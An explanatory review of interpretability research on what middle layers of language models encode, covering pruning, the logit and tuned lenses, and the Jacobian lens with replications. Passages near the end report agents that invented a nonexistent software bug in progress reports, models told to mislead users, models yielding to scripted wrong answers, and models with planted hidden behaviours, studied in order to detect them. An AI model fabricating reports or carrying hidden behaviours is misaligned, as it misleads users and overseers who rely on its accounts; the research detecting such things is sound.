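Different pruning methods tend to find dispensable layers in the same part of the model. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) lists the nine layers that two existing methods, Shortened LLaMA and ShortGPT, would remove from a model with about 7 billion parameters. Both selected layers 21 to 29, although they ranked them differently. SLEB, a third method, removes blocks according to their effect on the logits, without retraining, but its results get noticeably worse as it removes more of the model.

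### Whether the upper half composes or sharpens

A deep network could use its upper layers to combine earlier results into new ones, or to adjust the probabilities of tokens it has already singled out. Csordás and colleagues looked for signs of either, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B working on ten grade-school maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the update of each later layer $l$ changed:

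$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert},$$

where $u_l$ is the normal update and $\bar u_l$ the update after the skip. They kept the largest value over all positions and problems, so that a dependence which mattered only occasionally would still show up.

Layers in the lower half strongly affected the layers above them. Layers in the upper half hardly affected one another, yet skipping one changed the model's current output about as much as skipping a lower layer did. The results fit independent contributions from the upper layers better than mutual correction among them. If later layers compensated for a skipped one, skipping it should have changed the output less, except near the very top, where few layers remain to compensate.

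The result is compatible with the finding that most top predictions don't change after a deletion. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change in the output probabilities, while Lad and colleagues counted how often the top token stayed the same over a large sample.

Several other measurements changed at about the midpoint. Updates became smaller relative to the length of the hidden state. They had mostly pointed against the existing state in the later part of the lower half, which suggests that those layers were erasing some of it, and they began to reinforce it in the upper half. The logit lens's distribution also started moving quickly towards the final one at about the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

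### What later positions use

The same study bears on the content part of the strong claim. When the researchers skipped an upper-half layer only at earlier positions, the computation at later positions barely changed, except for the effect of a few layers near the top. This shows that upper layers add little for later tokens, but upper hidden states may still contain a lot that those tokens use, because the skip leaves in place whatever the lower layers wrote.

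A stronger intervention replaced the whole hidden state at one position and layer with an average over many texts. When Llama 3.1 8B was given an arithmetic question, this replacement damaged the answer in the lower half of the layers but had very little effect in the upper half. The results were less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but replacing states in the upper half again had little effect.

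So the content part of the claim fails in the lower half, because the hidden states there carry information that other positions need. A modified version of the claim holds up fairly well in the upper half. Those states may still contain much besides a prediction, but the model seems to make little use of it at other positions. However, the evidence is a handful of worked examples, and a separate test found isolated pairs of layers that build on each other across positions, much as induction heads do.

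Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems require more layers. The average depth at which layers influenced later positions stayed flat as the number of reasoning steps in a question or the difficulty of a maths problem increased, with 20 examples at each level. They then trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and the best match for each layer was usually the one at the same relative depth. The larger model appears to spread similar work over more, smaller steps. However, transformers trained from scratch on mathematics used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, so the architecture allows this.

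### Reasoning models and the timing of the switch

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied these methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They included versions that DeepSeek had trained on long written reasoning. They estimated the depth at which building gives way to refinement in three ways: where updates begin to reinforce the hidden state, where the logit lens's KL divergence from the output falls below half its maximum, and where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the output's by more than 30%. On grade-school maths, as a percentage of total depth, the results for the larger models were:

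| Model | Updates reinforce the state | Divergence below half its maximum | Top-five overlap above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Its reasoning version | 65% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 91% | 94% |
| Its reasoning version | 67% | 88% | 92% |

Neither training on reasoning nor harder tasks, up to competition mathematics, moved the switch to a deeper layer. Hu and colleagues infer that models trained on reasoning reason better because they write more steps, without any deeper computation per token.

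They treat the three measures as signs of one transition, but the table only weakly supports this. In Qwen2.5-32B, updates begin to reinforce the hidden state 13 layers before the logit lens reaches even a modest overlap with the output. During those 13 layers, the updates strengthen something that the model's output matrix doesn't yet decode as the final candidates. It could be a draft of the prediction in a different encoding, or features that later layers turn into a prediction. Either would be a problem for the format part of the claim at around three-quarters of the way up the model.

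The measures are also crude, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For the 1.5B reasoning model, the divergence criterion gave 75% of the model's depth on a test of everyday language but 7% on grade-school maths.

### Stopping early

If middle states were usable predictions, a model could save time by stopping once its prediction was confident enough. Early-exit systems such as DeeBERT (2020) and CALM (2022) do this, assuming that easy cases need fewer layers. Belrose and colleagues found some support for that assumption in Pythia 12B. On eleven multiple-choice tasks, they recorded the layer after which the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing. Answers to questions that the model had taken longer to learn during training tended to settle at later layers, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. This is compatible with the flat depth that Hu and colleagues reported. Hu and colleagues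 compared the average depth of a switch across tasks, while Belrose and colleagues compared when answers settled for different questions within the same task.

Most early-exit systems, however, need extra training. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) note in *Overthinking the Truth* that these systems usually either change how the model is trained or add trained decoders to its middle layers. If the format part of the strong claim were true, neither would be necessary, and the logit lens would work as an early exit for any model.

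Training a small decoder on a finished model can support the weak claim, as the tuned lens does. But changing the model's own training may teach its middle layers to make predictions they wouldn't otherwise make, so a model built to exit early is poor evidence about an ordinary one.

Stopping early also removes input that attention heads at later positions would normally take from the skipped layers. The erasure experiments suggest that this matters little if the model stops in the upper half of its layers, but much more if it stops lower down.

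### Better answers halfway up

In one setting, stopping early improves the answer. Halawi and colleagues gave 11 language models classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, preceded by up to 40 worked examples. In some prompts, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way, so that all positive reviews might carry the label "negative". They then decoded each layer with the logit lens.

Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the examples were correct, but when they were wrong, it followed almost the same curve at first and then fell. In GPT-J, the curves separated between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on nearly every dataset, and decoding after layer 16 beat the complete model on all but one. Training the models to follow instructions didn't remove the effect, and the tuned lens later gave similar results on models that the logit lens can't decode.

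The scoring makes these middle answers look more usable than they are. For tasks with two labels, a prediction counted as correct if the right label's probability was above its median over the dataset. This sensibly corrects for a constant preference for one label, but the wrong label may often have had the higher raw probability in predictions counted as correct. The middle layers distinguish the classes well, but their answers may not be usable without this correction.

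To find what lowers the accuracy, the researchers removed different parts of the upper layers. For GPT-J, they removed parts above layer 16:

| Part removed | Accuracy after wrong examples | Accuracy after correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Upper MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Upper attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Upper layers entirely | 47.7% | 64.0% |

The attention heads account for nearly all of the effect in GPT-J. The pattern was the same but weaker in the largest GPT-2, and in GPT-NeoX none of the removals made a clear difference after wrong examples. Five heads attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the current input and copy those labels into the prediction. Removing these five, about 1% of the total, closed 39% of the gap between correct and wrong examples on average and hardly affected performance after correct ones.

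This looks like a model revising a good answer into a bad one, but it could also be the sum of two separate sources of evidence. Suppose the right label leads by 1 in the middle layers, and the late heads add 2 to the wrong label, which then wins by 1. If the heads add 2 because the right label is ahead, they are revising the earlier answer. If they would add 2 whichever label was ahead, they are adding evidence from the examples to a running total. Removing the heads restores the right answer in both cases, so the removal experiment can't distinguish them.

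The evidence on what the heads respond to favours addition, since they copy labels from other positions and nothing in their described behaviour depends on which label currently leads. They do depend on the class of the current input, which they use to find earlier examples like it. If the middle state records that a review is positive, the logit lens may decode this as the answer "positive", while a late head uses the same information to find other positive reviews and copies the label "negative" from them, overruling the apparent draft answer.

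The last layer classifies the review less accurately than the middle layers do, but it may well predict the next token better, since a list that has labelled every positive review "negative" will probably continue that way. To settle whether the late heads revise or add, one could change the leading label in the middle state without changing the information about the input's class, then check whether those heads still write the same thing.

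## Decoding by average effect on the output: the Jacobian lens

Changing only the leading label in a middle hidden state requires knowing which direction represents that label at that layer. The unembedding matrix gives the right direction only for the last layer. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues trained to match the final prediction, gives a direction for every layer, but its training rewards directions that correlate with the prediction, whether or not they cause it. The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change in the hidden state affects the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and applied it mainly to the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the words they found in the middle layers weren't early predictions of the next token.

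### An average of derivatives

A small change to the hidden state at one position spreads through the remaining layers. It shifts the last hidden state at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The lens uses the average of these matrices,

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],$$

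where $h_{l,t}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ at position $t$. The average runs over all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text like that used in pre-training. The result is one square matrix per layer. To decode a hidden state, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the usual output step, $W_U\,N(J_l h_l)$, followed by softmax. (For Sonnet 4.5, the derivatives stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.)

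At a single position, the last hidden state is the middle one plus the later updates, so

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{l,t}} = I + \sum_{j>l} \frac{\partial u_{j,t}}{\partial h_{l,t}}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents what the residual connection passes through unchanged, and the sum represents the later layers' response. Setting $J_l = I$ gives the logit lens, which therefore ignores that response.

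The detour in the toy vocabulary shows how the Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens. Suppose layer 1 always outputs its result with the signs reversed, and layer 2 computes $h_2 = -h_1 + (0.1, 1.0)$. Layer 2 then turns the middle state $(-0.7, -1.0)$ into $(0.8, 2.0)$, as before. The logit lens decodes the middle state to token C, with a probability of 86%. The Jacobian of layer 2 is $-I$, so the Jacobian lens reverses the signs of the middle state before decoding it. It therefore decodes $(0.7, 1.0)$ and assigns token B a probability of 55%, the same as on the direct route.

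The constant $(0.1, 1.0)$ doesn't affect this, because the derivative of a constant is zero. In the earlier example where one layer subtracts a constant and the next adds it back, the Jacobian would be $I$, so the Jacobian lens would underrate B just as the logit lens does. The Jacobian lens therefore estimates the model's final probabilities poorly, and through most of Sonnet 4.5 it matches them even worse than the logit lens does.

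### What a hidden state could make the model say

The Jacobian for a single prompt combines a direction's general effect with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every context and also raises "eight" by 5 when the text asks about legs. In a question about legs, the direction's largest effect is on "eight". If only one context in fifty asks about legs, averaging over contexts reduces the effect on "eight" to 0.1 and leaves the effect on "spider" at 1. Averaging therefore keeps the words that a direction tends to promote across many contexts and dilutes its effects specific to one prompt.

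The average also includes effects on later positions, so a direction can score highly for "spider" by making the word more likely ten tokens later. This seems to matter less than averaging over contexts, since a version of the lens that used only the current position gave similar results.

The rows of $W_U J_l$ are the lens vectors for layer $l$, one for each token in the vocabulary. A high score for "spider" means that the hidden state lies partly along a direction that usually makes "spider" more likely. It doesn't mean that the model is about to write "spider", and the softmax percentages aren't forecasts. The matrix $J_l$ describes the effect of small changes, but the lens applies it to the whole hidden state, so the result only approximates the average effect.

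### Depth profile

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by depth, from 0 to 100. Before about layer 38, the decoded words were mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they often named concepts that the task required, and were "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token".

In most of the early layers, the lens's top tokens almost never included the model's next token. The share of positions where they did rose slowly through the middle layers and steeply in the last few. In the middle layers, the same word also tended to stay at the top over several neighbouring positions. A draft of the next token would have to change at almost every position, so this persistence is evidence that the words are not drafts of the next token.

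In one test, the researchers told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. They decoded the hidden states at "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly". In the earlier readable layers, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it switched to "edly", the token the model wrote next. The copied sentence contains no numbers, and the model never wrote "seven". If the strong claim were true, "seven" would have to be a rough version of "edly".

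This example doesn't show that the model was following the instruction, because in a larger set of trials, just mentioning the concept in the prompt made it appear among the decoded words almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Either way, the middle layers held something other than the next token.

The decoded words can follow the order of a calculation. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last position, the lens ranked 21 highest at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching hidden states from one run into another confirmed that each value mattered at the depth where the lens found it. Here the model combines earlier results into later ones instead of refining a first guess at 49, whereas Csordás and colleagues had found little sign that models use more depth for harder problems.

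The early layers are harder to interpret. Their lens vectors lie close together in a small subspace, so the lens can hardly distinguish between words, whatever the hidden state contains. To check that layer 38 marks a real change in the model, Gurnee and colleagues fed it blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Without using the lens, they measured where each hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two pure names. In the early layers, the position changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country's state, then switched abruptly to the other's. This suggests that the model does change at that depth, but it doesn't establish that earlier layers contain no words.

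### About 25 words at a time

There are more lens vectors than dimensions in the hidden state, so some combination of them can reproduce almost any hidden state exactly. Asking how much of a state consists of words therefore only makes sense if the number of words is limited. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state by adding positive amounts of a few lens vectors, and stopped when another vector improved the approximation less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at about 25 vectors. These never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained.

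The rogue dimensions in GPT-2 showed that a direction's share of the variance doesn't measure how much the model uses it. The 10% figure also depends on the vocabulary, because the lens has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write. In a separate experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers trained a model to find short phrases whose directions would reconstruct a hidden state. Ten four-token phrases per state explained 31% of the variance on average, and they could name things that single tokens couldn't. The researchers had first rescaled the hidden states to even out the variance between directions, so the 31% isn't directly comparable to the 10%.

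A set of 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read ranked among the top 25 tokens at one or more of the middle layers, and only one or two did at any single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them ranked in the top 25 at some middle layer once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't yet reached. The vectors for individual animals evidently represent the category together.

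A sparse autoencoder gives some idea of what the rest of the hidden state holds. Excluding features that directly promote the next token, at most about 15% of the autoencoder's features lined up with a small set of lens vectors. Those that didn't were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the loop variable in a piece of code. These features help the model predict text but don't represent anything it might output.

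### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses the decoded words, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged them. If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the amounts of each in a hidden state $h$ are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swapped state is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" becomes one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

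For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens decoded "spider" from the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

This intervention largely separates the effect through later layers from the direct effect on the logits, which earlier interventions on decoded predictions couldn't do. Adding the direction for "ant" directly to the last hidden state would promote "ant", not "6", so later layers must have used the animal to work out the number. If the swap worked because the "ant" vector also contains a little "6", it should work at the same depth as swapping the answers. But swapping the animals, countries and so on took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap put the expected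 new answer first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also tested whether the same concept would work as well when encoded in other directions. They built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts about a concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into a word-aligned part, made from a few lens vectors, and a remainder. In one experiment they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and in the other they asked it two-step questions.

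| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Word-aligned part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens-vector amounts held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

In the naming experiment, the word-aligned part made up only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. In the two-step questions it was roughly 10–15%.

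The naming result is not very surprising. Lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model output particular words, so swapping them should change the output word. The experiment also rescaled all the swaps to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the comparison measures the effect per unit of length, not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run. The two-step result is better evidence because the swapped word isn't the answer. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept in word-aligned form.

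One vector can also serve several later computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of 48 for number words at normal strength. The swaps failed mostly where the original word was weak in the hidden state before the swap. Models may handle small numbers without these directions, or represent those numbers in a way that doesn't match the tokens for number words.

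Another swap is relevant to the English words that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answered "大" (big), and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "长" (long). In this case, the part of the hidden state that decodes to English affected the Chinese output. The model could be translating from English, or it could be using a concept shared across languages that happens to lie near the English word.

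### What removal harms and spares

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, over layer ranges of different widths. Removing them over the widest range reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. The model's next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

After the removal, Sonnet 4.5 did nearly as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment, finding an answer in a given passage and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarising, analogies, writing sonnets and recalling trivia. On grade-school maths, the removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Presumably it relies less on holding the steps in its hidden states when it can write them down.

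Ordinary prediction may still need an early draft. The researchers left in place the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, to test reasoning without directly suppressing the answer. If the middle layers contained drafts of the next token, this rule would have protected most of them.

A test with line breaks avoids that problem. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with lines of about the same width and break its own lines in the right places, so it must keep track of the width. While it did this, no numbers appeared among the words decoded by the lens, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model uses the width in both cases, but puts it in word-aligned form only when it has to report it or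 calculate with it.

That is strong evidence against the content part of the strong claim, because predicting a line break as the next token depends on information that can't be read from the middle layers with the Jacobian lens. In a related test with Spanish prose, the word "Spanish" appeared both when the model was continuing the passage and when it was answering questions about it. Replacing it with "French" changed the answers to questions about the language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A readable word can therefore be present without affecting the model's current task.

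### Three lenses compared

The appendices compare the three lenses on Sonnet 4.5. They agree on the next token in the last few layers and differ below them.

| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | No better, apart from a constant |
| 38–58 | Intermediate steps | Mostly noise | Eventual output |
| 62–92 | Intermediate steps | Increasingly the same steps | Eventual output |
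| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

On one two-step question, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", the answer. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but returned fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens detects what kind of token the answer will be and returns the most likely one of that kind. If so, "red" at layer 38 may mean only that the model is going to name a colour. A question whose answer is a less common colour would help test this.

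The tuned lens's behaviour in the lowest third of the layers is also relevant to the dispute over early guesses. Its matrix there is almost the identity, and removing its learned constant makes its output nearly the same as the logit lens's. In Sonnet 4.5, at least, any improvement over the logit lens in those layers therefore comes from a constant that is the same for every input, not from information about the text that the logit lens missed.

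To compare the lenses more systematically, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that did not appear in the input and was not the predicted next token. The Jacobian lens recovered the step best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets, including the two-step questions, and substantial on the others. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction.

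The prompts favour the Jacobian lens, because a decoder trained to predict the next token will do badly wherever the right answer is something other than the next token. The tuned lens was trained to match the model's output distribution, and on that task it was best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was worst at most depths. The tuned lens is therefore still the better estimate of what can be predicted from a middle state, but the swaps and removals suggest that the Jacobian lens is better at finding the words later layers use.

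### Limits of the lens

Gurnee and colleagues list several limitations. Lens vectors exist only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The lens outputs an unordered list, which can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating how they relate. Some lists make no sense to human readers, and the authors don't know whether those lists reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name or content they fail to recognise. They also drew the boundary near layer 92 after looking at the data, and the next token sometimes appears below it.

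Averaging also limits what the lens can detect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a follow-up by Ostrow and colleagues, which found that the lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across contexts. A direction that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half would average out to zero, however much the model used it. The part of the hidden state that the lens leaves unexplained may include such directions. Another follow-up, by Yan and colleagues, found that the matrix mostly reflects effects over short distances and at a few positions, so the lens mainly shows what the model could say soon.

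### Tests on open models

Anthropic's models aren't public, so independent checks have to use other models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that its author replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and found that ten prompts were enough to fit a useful lens. The author accepts the case for the method but suspects that some of the evidence has other explanations or won't carry over to other models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also reports a replication on an open model, in one of the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. The two reports may describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two replications. Public demonstrations by Neuronpedia and Hugging Face let readers try small examples, including the spider question on a Qwen model.

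*Silent Dissent* is a more formal test because it fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting the test data. It used two-step facts such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", in which nobody names the linking entity, here the country. A model first answered correctly and then saw three scripted agents agree on a wrong answer. When the model gave in and repeated that answer, the researchers looked for the original linking entity in the hidden state. The scores below are the share of readings that rank this entity among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated entity.

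| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, with the model's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | below 0.03 | 0.25 |

These models were about to give one answer while their middle layers held a word that belonged to a different answer. Hiding the first answer rules out the explanation that the models worked backwards from their own earlier words.

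The advantage over the logit lens is less certain. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers had picked layers where the Jacobian lens did better on a separate set of facts. They chose Gemma's layers without reference to the logit lens, and in that model the two lenses scored almost the same, 0.82 and 0.78, when the model first answered alone. Without the cut-off at 100 tokens, the logit lens also ranked the original entity above the unrelated one, about as clearly as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more clearly in Gemma. In an exploratory test, adding the entity's lens vector restored the original answer only in the two Qwen models, although the entity was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model.

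The clearest failure is on GPT-2, where a LessWrong post, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports a score of 0 out of 11 at every setting tried. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the median rank of the target in early layers from 8,320 to about 400, but that was still roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens. One variant that seemed to do better on a different measure returned mostly commas and spaces, and relied on two of the three outlier entries that Timkey and van Schijndel had found.

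The GPT-2 result may reflect problems with estimation more than what the model represents. Positions at the start of a text have unusual hidden states, and a few extreme Jacobians can dominate an average. The logit lens also works best on GPT-2, so a correction has less to improve. But the Jacobian lens, which in principle corrects the logit lens, should at least match it, and here it did far worse. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and don't know how the structure they found depends on model size.

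Results from other uses of the lens are mixed as well. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B and decoded the resulting changes in its weights. The word naming the behaviour had a better median rank across layers with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. Its rank after combining the layers rarely improved, because the Jacobian lens promoted the same unrelated words in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings. However, it gives more weight to Jacobians that reveal the intermediate steps in a set of labelled problems, so finding such steps with it is weaker evidence that the model contains them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on 61 small models with planted behaviours and found that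 success depended strongly on how the behaviour had been trained in.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested whether word directions affect the output of Minerva-7B, an Italian model. In 25 cases, the model repeated a falsehood from the prompt although the lens could find the true answer in its middle layers. Removing the direction for the false word restored the right answer in 11 of these cases, while removing a random direction, an unrelated word or the true word restored none. A trained classifier could tell true from false with 77% accuracy at layer 10 of 32, but removing the direction it used restored no answers. Like the swaps in Claude, these results suggest that word-aligned directions have unusual influence over what a model says. They aren't evidence for the Jacobian lens in particular, because the experiments also used directions taken straight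 from the unembedding matrix.

### Dispositions and predictions

A list of decoded words proves no more here than it did with the logit lens. The better evidence is that swapping one of these words for another changes later steps in the way their meanings would suggest. In the models where this works, the middle layers hold words that the model could say, which differs from both the weak and the strong version of the original claim. The model never outputs some of these words, such as "nine" and "spider". The weak claim may still be true of the same hidden states, since they sometimes contain the next token or a planned rhyme. The strong claim has less support, because most of the readable words are not predictions and they take up only a small part of the state.

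One could keep the accumulation picture by counting everything a model might say as part of its output. This looser idea can be tested because it implies that changing what a model would say if asked should change its hidden states even when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They trained it only on these reflections. They then gave it 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and asked for a short progress report without asking it to reflect.

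Training lowered the reports' average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. It also made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more prominent in the middle layers before the model began its report. Removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On a second test, where the model had hidden instructions to mislead a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the words' vectors raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement on this test must depend on other words, or on parts of the hidden state that the lens doesn't decode.
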